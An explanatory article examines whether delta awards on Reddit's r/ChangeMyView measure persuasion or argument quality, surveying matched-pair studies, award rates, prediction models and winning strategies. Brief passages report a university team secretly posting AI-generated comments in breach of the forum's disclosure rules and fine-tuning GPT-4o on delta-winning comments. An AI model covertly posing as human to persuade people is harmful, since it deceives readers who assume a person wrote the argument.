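# Persuasion awards on r/ChangeMyView as a measure of AI argument quality

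## How ChangeMyView and its delta awards work

ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum where people post an opinion they hold but accept may be wrong, and other users try to change their minds. When a reply changes someone's view, that person gives its author a "delta", named after the Greek letter mathematicians use for change. The forum opened in January 2013. It had about 211,000 subscribers when Tan, Niculae and colleagues released a large collection of its threads with *Winning Arguments* (2016), and 3.8 million by the spring of 2025, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*.

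Researchers became interested in the forum because deltas show which of many arguments changed a particular person's view, something that is otherwise hard to study. AI developers and academics have since used deltas to test language models, and at least once to train one.

### One thread from post to award

The Next Web's *Reddit’s r/changemyview is a template for how all online discussion should be* (2019) describes a typical thread. The original poster, the user who states a view and invites challenges to it, argued that hospitals forcibly admit people with anorexia and make them gain weight, so they should also admit overweight people and force them to lose it. Another user replied that hospitals admit anorexic patients because of immediate and treatable dangers such as dehydration, low blood sugar or an irregular heartbeat, not because of the underlying mental illness. The user added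 that most overweight people are not in such immediate danger, and that doctors treat those who are as they would treat someone with an eating disorder.

The original poster gave this reply a delta. In the explanation, the poster conceded that a hospital would probably admit an obese patient with identifiable medical problems, and wrote that this "speaks to a small part of what I’ve been thinking", but did not withdraw the proposal.

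Most threads are less tidy because replies branch. A root-level comment replies directly to the original post, and further replies nest beneath it. Tan and colleagues print part of a thread on whether to legalize the tontine, an investment pool that splits each year's payout among the members still living. The excerpt has two root-level comments. Under the earlier one, the poster and a challenger argued politely and at length, and neither gave way. The poster awarded the later one a delta in their first answer to it. It was the only one of the excerpt's 17 replies that the poster credited with a change of view.

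A user awards a delta by posting a reply to the persuasive comment that includes the delta symbol or "!delta", as *Venire* (2024), a paper on a tool for forum moderators, explains. The forum also asks the user to explain why and how their view changed. A program called DeltaBot monitors the forum for the mark, as *Change My Frame* (2024) describes, then posts a confirmation and adds the delta to the commenter's total. These totals determine the rankings on a public leaderboard, the "deltaboard", which gives regular commenters something to compete for.

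### The rules behind the mark

The meaning of a delta depends heavily on the forum's rules, which Musi, Ghosh and Muresan (2018) quote from its wiki in *ChangeMyView Through Concessions*. An original poster must personally hold the view and be open to changing it, must explain the reasoning behind it in at least 500 characters, and must be available to start answering within three hours. A direct reply to the post must challenge at least one aspect of the stated view, however minor, or ask a clarifying question. Users may not be rude or hostile, or accuse anyone of being unwilling to change their view. Tan and colleagues note that the forum did not have all of its rules at the start. An award from 2013 and one from 2018 therefore may not have been given under the same conditions.

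These rules filter both the people who post and the arguments they receive. Posters have already said they are open to changing their view, so the forum is a good place to look for persuasion but a poor guide to how people react to arguments they did not ask for. The direct replies to a post are almost all opposing arguments, because users who agree with the original view may not say so there, although they may in comments lower in the thread.

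A partial change of view is enough for a delta. Under the rule, users should award one if they have acknowledged, or even hinted, that their view has changed "in some way", and a small change was enough in the hospitalization thread. Researchers sometimes set a higher threshold. One prompt in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) has a language model predict, as an outside observer, whether a reply won a delta, and defines the necessary change as "a total shift or a substantial adjustment". The change in the hospitalization thread arguably falls short of that, so a model that followed the prompt could predict no delta for a comment that received one.

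Any user, not just the original poster, can award a delta to a comment that changed their view, according to the forum's page on the system, which The Next Web quotes. Tan and colleagues count only deltas from the original poster. Much later work does the same, often because it uses their data.

Moderators enforce rules for both posters and challengers. Tan and colleagues report that moderators check whether posters explain themselves at the required length and engage with challengers promptly. According to *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019), a moderator may remove a comment that is rude, does not challenge the original post, or breaks a site-wide Reddit policy. A notice then replaces the text, and a user's third removal within six months triggers a temporary ban. For a time, moderators also added a footnote to original posts reminding users that "downvotes don’t change views".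 The arguments that compete for deltas have therefore been filtered for civility and relevance before anyone studies them.

By April 2025 the forum also prohibited bots and required users to disclose any use of AI to generate a comment, Engadget reports. A University of Zurich team broke these rules by secretly posting AI-generated comments, and admitted doing so in a statement that appears in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Under such rules, a poster who gives a delta has reason to assume that a person wrote the comment, unless its author has disclosed otherwise.

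### Half of threads, one comment in two hundred

An award rate is the share of comments that received a delta, and it can't be interpreted without knowing which comments were counted. In *Is This Post Persuasive?*, Wei, Liu and Li (2016) kept only threads from January 2014 to January 2015 with more than 100 comments. Of these 1,785 threads, 886 (49.6%) contained at least one comment that won a delta. Of the 374,472 comments in those threads, 2,056 won a delta, which is 0.5%, or about one in 182.

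The two percentages describe the same conversations, and a little arithmetic connects them. Threads with an award had 2.3 awarded comments each, on average (2,056 ÷ 886). Across all the threads, with and without awards, that comes to 1.15 per thread. The average thread ran to about 210 comments, and 1.15 ÷ 210 gives 0.55%. Written out in full:

award rate per comment = (share of threads with an award × awarded comments per such thread) ÷ comments per thread

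= (0.496 × 2.32) ÷ 209.8 ≈ 0.0055

A thread counts as a success if any of its roughly 210 comments succeeds, whereas each comment has to succeed by itself. Many comments aren't attempts to persuade the poster. A count of all comments includes the poster's own replies, arguments between challengers and, unless researchers remove them, DeltaBot's confirmations. Someone who saw only the success rate for threads might conclude that ChangeMyView users are easy to persuade, while someone who saw only the rate for comments might conclude that hardly anyone ever persuades them.

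The rate of awards also depends on which threads are counted. *ARGUS* (Nabhani, Pianzola and colleagues, 2026) uses the collection that Tan and colleagues released, which runs from January 2013 to August 2015 and includes short threads. It reports 11,643 deltas across 20,436 posts and 1,017,724 comments, or 0.57 deltas per post and 1.1 per 100 comments. The long threads that Wei and colleagues selected had about twice as many awards per thread and about half as many per comment. This comparison is rough because the periods differ and Wei and colleagues describe deltas as given by users in general, without limiting their count to those from original posters. But one would expect this pattern if extra comments add chances of an award, with each adding less than the last.

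Success rates are much higher when measured over a narrower set of comments. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) puts the typical rate at 10–15% of counterarguments. This is about ten times the rate per comment in the full collection, probably because the pool is smaller and more carefully chosen. *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (2026), which keeps only posts on social, ethical, moral or political issues, counts users instead and finds that 91.3% had received no delta.

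Comparisons between AI systems and people can go badly wrong if they use the wrong human success rate. Suppose a system posts one root-level comment in each of 100 threads and wins five deltas. It would look about ten times as persuasive as the forum's users against the 0.5% rate from Wei and colleagues, but only a third to half as persuasive against a rate of 10–15%. Neither comparison is sound. A fair one would use human root-level comments on similar posts, preferably posted at a similar point in the discussion, because Tan and colleagues found that early challengers win more often than late ones.

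### What the mark stands in for

Deltas are easy to count, so they could serve as a proxy for either of two things that are hard to measure. One is persuasiveness, which is how much an argument changes what its reader believes. The other is argument quality, which is how well an argument supports its conclusion, whether or not it persuades anyone.

A thread that Nabhani and colleagues reproduce shows why persuasiveness and argument quality need separate names. The original poster called "be yourself" a totally useless piece of advice. The comment that won the delta was a personal story. The commenter used to act on dates like the person he thought the woman wanted, until his parents, some friends and finally a date had all told him to be himself, and the advice sank in. The poster cited this example when giving the delta, so by their own account the comment persuaded them. Its quality is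 harder to judge. A single true case in which the advice helped refutes "totally useless", but it is weak evidence about how often the advice helps, and the poster had no way to check that the story was true.

Wei and colleagues also note that a high-quality comment may change nobody's mind. They preferred another proxy, the karma score, which is a comment's upvotes minus its downvotes. The two measures partly overlap. In threads with an award, 78.7% of the awarded comments had a karma score above the thread's median. Karma is also flawed because comments posted early collect more of it.

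Deltas appeal to AI researchers mainly because they are free. In supervised learning, a model trains on examples labeled with the right answer, and researchers often have to pay people for those labels. ChangeMyView users supply them unprompted. "Hooray for supervised learning!" Tan wrote in a 2016 blog post introducing the data. Deltas can also be used to score a finished model. According to Retraction Watch, OpenAI has used material from the forum to test how persuasive its models are. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) reports that the Zurich team used deltas in training. For one arm of its experiment, the team further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on comments that had won them.

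There are three views of what a delta measures, and the answer determines what a model gains from such training and what a high score proves. One view is that a delta is direct evidence of persuasion, because the person whose view was challenged reports the change and identifies the comment responsible. Another is that a delta records only a single user's yes-or-no acknowledgment, which is narrower than a changed mind. *Change My View?* (2026) describes this acknowledgment as "idiosyncratic" and almost certain to understate smaller shifts in belief. The most ambitious view is that a delta is a sign of truth and argument quality, because people who are open to correction and have to explain their awards will tend to reward good arguments.

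## The case that an award is direct evidence of persuasion

Researchers who study persuasion usually have to set it up themselves. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues, 2026) describes two datasets made this way. In one, from the AI company Anthropic, people rated their agreement with a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument about it and rated the claim again. In the other, *Persuasion for Good*, one user of Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, tried to persuade another to give money to charity. In both cases the researchers chose the subject, and the participants may never have thought about it before.

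The main argument for treating a delta as direct evidence of persuasion is that people are better placed than anyone else to report their own opinions. Posters on ChangeMyView also choose the view themselves, and nobody pays them to concede.

Hidey and McKeown (2018), in *Persuasive Influence Detection*, reprint a thread whose poster argued that nations are just lines on a map. A challenger linked to an article on "social facts", conceded that the poster might have a valid point, and asked whether people would be better off without any such structure. The poster awarded a delta, praised the definition and wrote that the "third paragraph raises points I can’t answer". Only the poster could report which paragraph had been persuasive, though an outside rater might have guessed that the comment would succeed.

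The forum also records failed arguments. Several people argue against the same view, held by the same person for the same stated reasons, and most of them fail to change it. Tan and colleagues regard this as a major advantage of ChangeMyView, along with the fact that the participants themselves label individual arguments. They found no other debate site that combined these features with posters who had said they were open to other views. *Change My View?*, the paper that calls the delta idiosyncratic, also calls it a "rare empirical anchor" for studying changes of belief outside the laboratory.

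### Matching winners with losers

Tan and colleagues collected the discussions that began between January 2013 and August 2015, leaving out those whose original poster had since deleted their account. They used the 18,363 discussions up to 7 May 2015 to find patterns and held back the 2,263 later ones to test whether the patterns recurred. The two sets together contain about 1.26 million comments. The earlier set has 12,351 original posters and nearly 70,000 participants.

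Simply comparing all winning comments with all losing ones would have been misleading. Some topics and some posters yield more easily than others, so a comment might win because its author chose an easy target. The authors therefore built matched pairs. For each challenger who won a delta, they searched the same discussion for an unsuccessful challenger whose root-level comment used the most similar vocabulary. They measured similarity as

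J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

where A and B are the sets of distinct words in the two comments, without common function words such as "the" and "of". The top of the fraction counts the words that appear in both comments and the bottom counts the words that appear in either. Two comments with identical vocabularies score 1, and two with no word in common score 0.

Each root-level comment had to contain at least 50 words, which excluded most clarifying questions. Each discussion needed at least ten challengers, and at least three failed attempts had to come before the poster's last reply, so that the poster had probably seen some of them. This left 3,456 pairs from the earlier period and 807 from the later one. Random guessing would pick the winner of a pair half the time.

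The design holds the poster, the view and, roughly, the subject of the argument fixed. It doesn't fix length, because the authors had too few comments to match on both length and vocabulary. They instead ran the comparison three ways: on the root-level comments alone, on everything each challenger wrote in the exchange, and on root-level comments after cutting the longer one to the length of the shorter.

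The original poster may never have read some of the losing comments. *The language of opinion change on social media* (2022), which uses a larger collection of posts on social and political subjects, includes an additional comparison that largely avoids this problem. It compares the 38,165 comments that won a delta with 504,550 that the original poster answered, and so almost certainly read, without awarding one.

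### Two replies about speed limits

One of the pairs that Tan and colleagues print concerns a post arguing that people should be free to drive at any speed, except in places such as school zones, as long as they don't drive recklessly. The poster thought people would drive better if they felt comfortable and weren't watching for police.

One challenger gave a numbered list of problems with having no speed limit. Nobody could say what counts as reckless, drivers would find it hard to judge when to pass, and insurers and courts would struggle to assign blame after an accident. To illustrate the last problem, the challenger made up an exchange in which two drivers accuse each other. The other challenger asked the poster to imagine every driver they pass in a day choosing their own speed. A driver doing 65 mph on a highway would come up behind one doing 40 with barely time to react. This challenger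 argued that speed limits protect people by making other drivers' speeds more predictable.

The second reply, which won the delta, is longer, at roughly 190 words against 110. The losing reply disputes the poster's own term, using "reckless" or "recklessly" three times. The winning reply uses neither word and raises a danger the post didn't mention, the difference in speed between cars. Both features are typical of winning replies. Neither comment contains a link, though, and the winner has worse spelling ("there own speed").

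Both challengers addressed the same person about the same post, so the poster's general stubbornness can't explain why one succeeded and the other failed. Chance or the order in which the poster read their replies could still explain it.

### What winning replies had in common

Word overlap with the original post separated replies that won an award from those that didn't better than anything else Tan and colleagues tested. They measured overlap in four ways, each applied to all words, to function words and to content words, which carry most of the meaning. Winning replies shared more words with the post, but a smaller proportion of their content words came from it.

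Both can be true because winning replies tended to be longer. Suppose a post contains 80 distinct content words. One reply has 100, of which 25 also appear in the post, and a shorter reply has 50, of which 20 do. The longer reply uses more of the post's words (25/80, or 31%, against 25%), but a smaller share of its own words appear in the post (25%, against 40%). It also scores lower on the similarity formula (25/155 = 0.16, against 20/110 = 0.18).

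The pattern reversed for function words, with winners resembling the post more closely. Successful challengers may have echoed the poster's style while adding new content, but the finding about style is less secure. When the authors cut the replies to equal length, winners were less similar to the post on every measure, so only the result for content words held up.

Winning replies also contained more links, both in total and per word, even after the replies were cut to equal length. The paper contrasts this with the "backfire effect", the claim that contrary evidence makes people hold their deepest convictions more firmly. Winning replies used calmer language too.

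The evidence on hedging is weaker. Winning replies contained more hedges such as "it could be the case", which may make an argument easier to accept, but the difference was no longer significant when comments were cut to equal length. The extra hedges may only reflect the greater length of winning replies. The paper cautions against dismissing such features altogether, because cutting a comment can remove the part that mattered.

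They then trained a simple statistical model on the earlier pairs and tested it once on the later ones. Picking the longer root-level comment was right about 60% of the time, and a model that used the comments' individual words was right 59.6%. Using word overlap with the post raised accuracy to 65.1%. When they included everything the challengers wrote in the exchange, length alone was 66% accurate, and overlap added about five percentage points. Overlap still beat chance by about 14 points when the comments were the same length and length therefore couldn't help.

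If posters awarded deltas at random, no method could reliably beat 50% at picking the winning comment in new pairs. These results show that awards depend on something in the comments or something correlated with it. They don't show that adding links or avoiding the poster's vocabulary would win more deltas, and the paper explicitly makes no causal claims. A model that used vocabulary overlap with the post chose the wrong comment in about a third of pairs.

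### Timing, persistence and numbers

Challengers have less control over the course of a discussion than over their own wording. In posts that attracted at least ten challengers, Tan and colleagues found that each of the first two was about three times as likely to win a delta as the tenth. Experienced users might both arrive sooner and argue better, so the researchers repeated the analysis with first-time participants and found that arriving early still helped. Order of entry mattered less within the matched pairs, where using it to pick the winner was right only 54.3% of the time in the earlier set.

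Challengers who had some back-and-forth with the poster were more likely to succeed, but long exchanges almost never ended in a delta. About one in 3,000 challengers who made five replies in a one-to-one exchange succeeded, and none of the 129 who made six or more did.

Posters were more likely to award a delta when more people challenged their view, although each additional challenger added less. This could be because posters give in to the weight of numbers, or because a larger crowd is more likely to produce the one argument that fits. Among branches of two to four replies, where challengers usually pursue a single line of argument, those with one challenger earned deltas more often than those of the same length with several. This favors the second explanation, and so the view that posters award deltas in response to arguments rather than social pressure. The comparison isn't conclusive,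 because weak opening comments may be more likely to prompt other people to join in.

People who had made more attempts to change someone's view had higher success rates, but those who had tried to change at least 16 views did no better in their later attempts than in their earlier ones. They may have been persuasive from the start, or they may have moved on to harder posts.

"Winning Arguments" (Tan et al., 2016) also tried to predict from the original post alone whether anyone would change the poster's view. It used posts with at least ten challengers and at least one reply from the poster, 10,743 for training and 1,529 for testing. The best model had an AUC of 0.54. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen post whose author was persuaded than to one whose author was not, so 0.5 is equal to guessing. In a pilot, people shown two posts and asked which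 poster had been persuadable did no better than chance.

Posters were more likely to give a delta if they wrote "I", "me", "help" or "please", and less likely if they wrote "we", "us", "certain", "nothing" or "wrong". But overall, the way people state a view only weakly predicts whether they will give it up. This could be because the outcome depends on the arguments they then read, but it could also be because posters differ in ways their writing doesn't show.

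### The order of an argument and its target

Two studies from 2018 used the same collection to examine more than word counts. Hidey and McKeown asked whether the order of a challenger's points matters. They trained a neural network that processes a reply sentence by sentence and retains information from earlier sentences. The table gives its accuracy on the later matched pairs.

| Method | Root-level comment only | All of the challenger's replies |
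|---|---|---|
| Individual words | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| Word overlap with the post | 65.2% | 69.2% |
| Network reading the replies in order | 67.5% | 71.5% |
| Network with the original post and word overlap added | 69.0% | 71.9% |

Hidey and McKeown tested order more directly in a related task, in which the network predicted whether one challenger's replies had won a delta. When they removed the part that tracks sequence, AUC fell from 0.755 to 0.732. Order therefore seems to carry a little information about success, though the smaller network may also have done worse because it was less powerful.

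Their test of outside raters supports the case for deltas better. Crowdworkers read 200 discussions, each with one winning and one losing challenger, and chose the more convincing side. They had to spend at least five minutes on each discussion and justify their answers. The majority choice matched the delta only 54.8% of the time, while the network scored 72.0% on the same discussions. If a delta records whether one poster's mind changed, there's no reason to expect strangers' choices to match it, and asking the poster is the only good way to find out. But the low agreement could also mean that awards depend partly on accidents that have little to do with the argument.

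Jo, Poddar and colleagues (2018), in *Attentive Interaction Model*, looked at what successful comments attack. In the threads they read, they noticed that challengers often corrected minor points to little effect, even when the corrections were valid. In one example, a poster dismissed DNA tests, especially for dogs, as "bullshit", and mentioned a test showing that the poster's mother was a quarter black. A challenger who disputed the inference about the mother's ancestry got no delta. The poster gave one to a challenger who explained how DNA can mutate or be copied wrongly, and concluded that the tests have limits but aren't worthless.

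Researchers built a neural network that weights each sentence of the original post by how open to attack it seems, then compares those sentences with the comment. It predicted which comments won awards with an AUC of 0.720, against 0.709 for a simpler model that used only the words and phrases in the comment. This small gain disappeared on topics absent from the training data. For 30 posts, a native English speaker who didn't know which comment had won also marked the two sentences that a winning and a losing comment each addressed. Winning comments addressed sentences with higher weights on average. For a post against testing trigonometry on the SAT, an American college entrance exam, the network gave most weight to the sentences about college and exam sections. The winning comment answered the complaint about admissions, and the losing one defended trigonometry as part of geometry.

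Jo and colleagues also point out that a delta can be an imprecise label. A poster may read a comment without being persuaded, talk to other people, and then return to give the first comment a delta, even though the later conversation may deserve some of the credit. In such cases, they moved the label to the comment the poster had probably read last. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *I understand your perspective*, instead credit all of the winner's earlier comments in the exchange. The same delta can therefore mark different text as persuasive, depending on who prepares the data. This makes a delta better evidence that a view changed than of which words changed it.

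### What people did after giving a delta

A stronger test would look for effects outside the thread, and Tan and colleagues named behavior as a subject for future work. Petruzzellis, Monti and colleagues (2022) looked for such effects in *On the Relation Between Opinion Change and Information Consumption on Reddit*. They followed about 29,000 people who had posted on ChangeMyView about social or political subjects, of whom 13,871 had given a delta. They compared the year before the post with the year after, recording which of 51 political and social forums on Reddit each person started or stopped commenting in.

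People who had given a delta were significantly more likely to join or leave seven of the 51 forums. For example, they were roughly 20% more likely to leave r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, although Reddit restricted and eventually banned that forum. Across all 51 forums, there was no overall difference between people who had given a delta and those who hadn't. Posting on ChangeMyView at all was a better sign of later change. Its posters had about 1.5 times the odds of changing that users of a general question-and-answer forum had.

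This gives the persuasion view a little support. The study is observational, so something else may have prompted both the delta and the move. The lack of an overall effect isn't strong evidence against the persuasion view either, because someone who changes their mind about one tax or law has no obvious reason to start reading different forums.

### A standard corpus that ends in 2015

Tan and colleagues made their data public, with the pairs already matched and 807 of them set aside for testing. Anyone with a new method could run it on those 807 pairs and compare the result with earlier ones. Labruna and colleagues, who use all 4,263 pairs, call the collection a "well-established benchmark". They also found one pair in which the winning and losing messages were identical.

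At least five other papers from 2026 draw on it. Dönmez and Falenska start with the whole collection, Nabhani and colleagues use its threads to study storytelling in arguments, and *Change My View?* uses a subset. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) uses 400 of the pairs. *Persuasion Index* (2026) uses 8,526 replies from ConvoKit, a public library of conversation data. That is exactly twice 4,263, so these are presumably the same pairs split into individual replies. Newer collections exist, but the one *Have You Been Convinced?* (2026) samples 500 threads from ends in September 2017, so even its latest threads are about nine years old.

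A clear benefit of using old threads is that none of the comments can come from a modern language model. Dönmez and Falenska point out that people wrote all of theirs before 2016, and *A Similarity Measure for Comparing Conversational Dynamics* (2025) gives the same reason for using ChangeMyView threads that end in 2018. Researchers who study how people persuade one another, or who need human comments to compare with a model's, can't be as confident that people wrote the comments in threads from 2025.

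But ChangeMyView had about 18 times as many subscribers in the spring of 2025 as when the collection came out, and the kinds of comments that earn deltas may have changed. A model trained on the collection's awards would learn what persuaded people who posted on the forum between 2013 and 2015.

The age of these threads is also a problem when testing language models, because the models' training data may include the threads and the replies announcing the deltas. A model could then pick the winner because it had memorized the result. Labruna and colleagues therefore repeated their work on Anthropic's dataset, which came out after the training cutoffs of the models they used. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* includes a direct test for memorized awards.

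## The case that an award records less than a changed mind

A poster who gives a delta reports that a comment changed their view in some way. The poster doesn't have to say how much their view changed, and nobody checks later whether the change lasted. Anyone who counts deltas as changed minds is therefore making assumptions about the size, cause and duration of the change.

### Reversals, qualifications and conceded points

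*Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, May 2026) divides the changes behind a delta into three kinds. The poster may explicitly abandon the original view, revise or qualify it, or acknowledge a good point without fully changing their mind. The forum uses the same delta for all three.

Some of the threads described earlier show how much the change behind an award can vary. The poster who had called "be yourself" useless advice wrote "you have changed my view", which reads like a reversal. The poster who thought nations were just lines on a map admitted to having no answer to some points. That is only a conceded point, since people often can't answer an argument and still don't believe its conclusion. The hospitalization thread is harder to classify, because the poster's small admission could have qualified the proposal or conceded a point that left it intact.

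*How to not earn a delta*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, raises a similar doubt. It summarizes a podcast about ChangeMyView data. According to the podcast, people who stated their initial views at greater length and in more detail were more likely to award a delta. The post suggests that these people may have changed their minds only on a minor point. A longer statement contains more claims, so challengers have more chances to find a mistake.

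Defenders of the delta can reply that the forum's rules deliberately count partial change as change. Because persuasiveness is a matter of degree, this is a good reason not to treat such awards as errors, but it is a weaker defense of adding deltas up. Suppose one AI system wins ten deltas in 100 threads, all for correcting minor points, and another wins five in 100, all for reversing the poster's view. The first has twice the success rate but has probably changed people's beliefs less. Researchers could use the posters' explanations to sort awards by kind, but the prediction studies described so far used only the yes-or-no label.

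### Credit for manners or effort

A poster may also give a delta partly as a thank-you. *Persuasive language*, a linguistic study of the forum, describes deltas as a "validation system" alongside karma. A delta gives the recipient public credit, and the poster only has to write an explanation and perhaps give up a little pride. Posters also have a reason to look open-minded, because the rules require them to be open to changing their view.

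In the thread about nations, the challenger was courteous and the poster replied with compliments. Someone who was merely grateful for a thoughtful reply could have written a similar response. The longer of the two replies about speed limits won, so the poster may have been giving credit for effort. But longer replies also have room for more arguments, so we can't tell from length alone whether the poster was rewarding the effort or the arguments.

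The required explanation gives some protection against deltas awarded out of politeness, because a poster who only wants to be polite can more easily say thank you without one. Matched pairs also help, since they rule out a generous poster as the explanation, but they don't control for differences between the challengers. If the winner was also friendlier, the comparison can't show whether friendliness or the argument made the difference.

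Knowing how freely each poster gives deltas would be useful, but most posters leave too little evidence to judge. In Petruzzellis and colleagues' data, 84.1% of people who gave a delta gave only one.

### Changes that leave no mark

Deltas can also miss real changes. In the thread on tontines, the poster argued at length with one challenger and gave that challenger no award. The thread would look the same whether the exchange left the poster entirely unmoved, made them slightly less confident, or made them more receptive to the other comment that won.

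*The language of opinion change on social media* treats a poster's reply without a delta as "further evidence" that the comment didn't change the poster's view. This is probably true of most such comments, but there are about 13 of them for every comment that earned a delta. If, for illustration, 5% of them had produced a small change that the poster didn't mark, there would be about two such changes for every three deltas. Nobody knows the real figure.

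Kal Turnbull, who founded the forum, later launched a separate Change My View site. Users there could mark a comment as illuminating as well as award a delta, according to Engadget (2019). A second mark like this lets people credit a comment that taught them something but didn't change their view.

The r/ChangeMyView rules ask users to award a delta even if they have only hinted at a change of view, so small changes should not go unrecorded. Defenders of the measure can add that any missing deltas make the count conservative, which is how Freeborn and colleagues treat their own estimates of how often persuasion happens. Comparisons between types of argument are less reliable, because an argument that works slowly, after the poster has left the thread, would earn fewer deltas than one that prompts a quick admission, even if the slower one produced more change.

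### Nobody asks before, after or a month later

Posters don't have to say how confident they are in their view, so someone who was 95% sure and someone who was 55% sure can write the same post and give the same delta. Anthropic's dataset is better in this respect because people rated their agreement with a claim before and after reading an argument.

The forum also doesn't check whether posters keep their new views. In the "be yourself" thread, the poster gave a delta because of a stranger's story about dating. The poster might have returned to the old opinion within a week after a bad date, and the delta would still stand.

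No published study appears to have asked posters what their deltas meant, or compared deltas with measured changes in attitude. The closest thing to a follow-up is by Petruzzellis and colleagues, who studied which Reddit communities people later joined or left. That is only weak evidence of whether they still held the view.

Researchers have yet to ask posters to rate their agreement with their own view from 0 to 100 when they post it, when the discussion ends and a month later, whether or not they give a delta. These ratings would show how much posters' views usually change when they give a delta, how often their views change without one and how quickly the changes fade. Neither the explanations nor matched pairs can show this. Defenders can fairly count a change of mind that later fades, but a delta is then evidence only of immediate persuasion.

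### Who asks to be challenged

Some posters may have started to change their minds before posting, since the forum also welcomes people who "want help changing their view", as quoted by Tan and colleagues. In an interview carried by South Carolina Public Radio (2017), Turnbull mentioned "people with views that they are embarrassed about". Such posters may already want to give up their view, and the winning comment may only complete the change.

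Posters also differ from other Reddit users. Petruzzellis and colleagues compared people who had posted on ChangeMyView about social or political subjects with users of a general question-and-answer forum. The ChangeMyView posters had commented in an average of 107 communities, against 46 for the others, and had written nearly four times as many comments.

Posters also choose the topic, so they can post opinions they hold lightly and leave out those they would never give up. Researchers classified about 46,000 of 65,000 posts as social or political, but *Change My View?* cautions that the forum has relatively few posts on polarizing political topics or non-Western issues.

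The topic may affect which arguments succeed. Petruzzellis and colleagues cite Priniski and Horne (2018), who found that factual evidence helped change minds on ChangeMyView in general but not on social and moral questions, even though people offered evidence more often on those questions.

Matched pairs are the defenders' best reply to the selection problem, because both challengers face an equally willing poster. Pairs are therefore a sound way to compare arguments on the forum, but the comment that works better on a willing poster could work worse on a hostile stranger. An AI system that wins many deltas has shown that it can persuade people who volunteered to be challenged on an opinion they chose.

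### Ten strategies and a weak forecast

Freeborn and colleagues found that considerate comments win awards more often. They favor the explanation that such comments are more persuasive, but the same pattern would also appear if posters partly reward manners.

The researchers used 3,051 posts and 293,297 comments from 34,911 users, part of the collection that Tan and colleagues released. A language model described the strategies in each reply in a word or two, producing more than 1,700 phrases. The model then grouped the phrases, and the researchers revised the groups into ten categories. Finally, the model recorded which of the ten each reply used.

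The researchers used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an outcome vary with several factors at once, to relate these labels to awards. A positive coefficient means that a strategy goes with higher odds of an award. The p-value is the probability of getting a coefficient at least as far from zero as the one observed if there were no real association.

| Strategy | Coefficient | p-value |
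|---|---|---|
| Conceding and compromising | +0.86 | <0.001 |
| Building empathy and rapport | +0.39 | <0.001 |
| Establishing credibility and authority | +0.07 | 0.298 |
| Emotional appeals and manipulation | +0.02 | 0.805 |
| Setting boundaries and limitations | −0.10 | 0.519 |
| Reframing and redefining | −0.11 | 0.086 |
| Providing alternative perspectives | −0.14 | 0.157 |
| Using logical reasoning and evidence | −0.16 | 0.029 |
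| Challenging assumptions and arguments | −0.37 | <0.001 |
| Deflecting and diverting attention | −0.48 | <0.001 |

The regression also multiplies each strategy by a language model's forecast of whether the poster would give a delta, so its coefficients are not average effects. In a simple regression, a coefficient of 0.86 would multiply the odds of a delta by e^0.86, or about 2.4, and one of −0.48 would multiply them by about 0.6. Here, the coefficients don't show that conceding a point more than doubles a challenger's chances.

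The forecasts came from two versions of Llama, a family of language models made by Meta. The researchers cut each discussion off at a random point and asked the model to rate, from 1 to 10, how likely the poster was to change their opinion. They converted a rating k to a probability f = (k − 1)/9 and scored the forecasts as follows:

Brier score = average of (f − y)²

Brier skill score = 1 − (Brier score ÷ reference forecast's Brier score)

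Here y is 1 if the poster gave a delta and 0 if not. A lower Brier score is better, and a negative skill score means the model did worse than the reference.

| Model | Brier score, raw | Brier score, rescaled | Skill score, raw | Skill score, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.282 | 0.236 | −0.222 | −0.022 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.312 | 0.238 | −0.350 | −0.030 |

Even after the researchers rescaled the forecasts using a small amount of data, both models did slightly worse than the reference they call "climatological", a weather-forecasting term for predicting the average rate every time.

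The F1 score, which combines the share of predicted awards that were correct with the share of actual awards that were predicted, makes the rescaled forecasts look better than they were. Rescaling raised the larger model's F1 score from 0.555 to 0.776. But the skill scores imply that the reference forecast had a Brier score of about 0.231. If that forecast was always the average award rate, the rate must have been about 36% or 64%. At 64%, predicting a delta every time would give an F1 score of 0.78.

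### Does conceding a point win the award?

Freeborn and colleagues suggest that a concession helps by establishing common ground, after which the poster gives the challenger's evidence a fairer hearing. But a challenger may also concede because the exchange is already going well. Suppose a poster writes that a challenger has a fair point but that another worry remains. The challenger agrees that the worry is reasonable, adds a further argument and receives a delta. The poster had started to give way before the challenger conceded anything. A stubborn poster may attract blunt refutations and give no deltas.

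Including the language model's forecast in the regression could have reduced this problem, since the forecast was based on part of the discussion and might have reflected how it was going. But the forecast was less accurate than predicting the average rate every time, so it is a poor control for the direction of the discussion.

Musi and colleagues provide a better test, because they used matched pairs from the same collection. They counted concessions, in which a challenger agrees with someone else's point and then makes a contrasting one. In one example, a commenter agrees that the quality of a Peter Jackson film matters, but argues that two good versions of it might simply be different. They searched for four connectives ("but", "though", "however" and "while") and had people judge whether each one introduced a concession.

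Across three hand-labeled samples, Musi and colleagues found 262 concessions in awarded comments and 314 in unawarded ones. Awarded comments contained 45% of the concessions and 42% of the connectives, so about the same share of connectives, such as "but", marked a concession in both groups. The difference was statistically significant in only one sample, where unawarded comments had more concessions. Musi and colleagues suggest that this kind of politeness is so normal on ChangeMyView that posters see it as routine.

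The study by Freeborn and colleagues doesn't directly contradict the +0.86, because it used a broader category that includes offers of compromise and attempts to find common ground, and a language model did the labeling. Still, concessions of the narrower kind had no clear advantage once the comparison held the poster and the topic fixed, which gives reason to doubt that conceding by itself wins awards. Researchers could test this further by looking only at comments written before the poster had replied to anyone, when challengers couldn't yet tell how the discussion was going.

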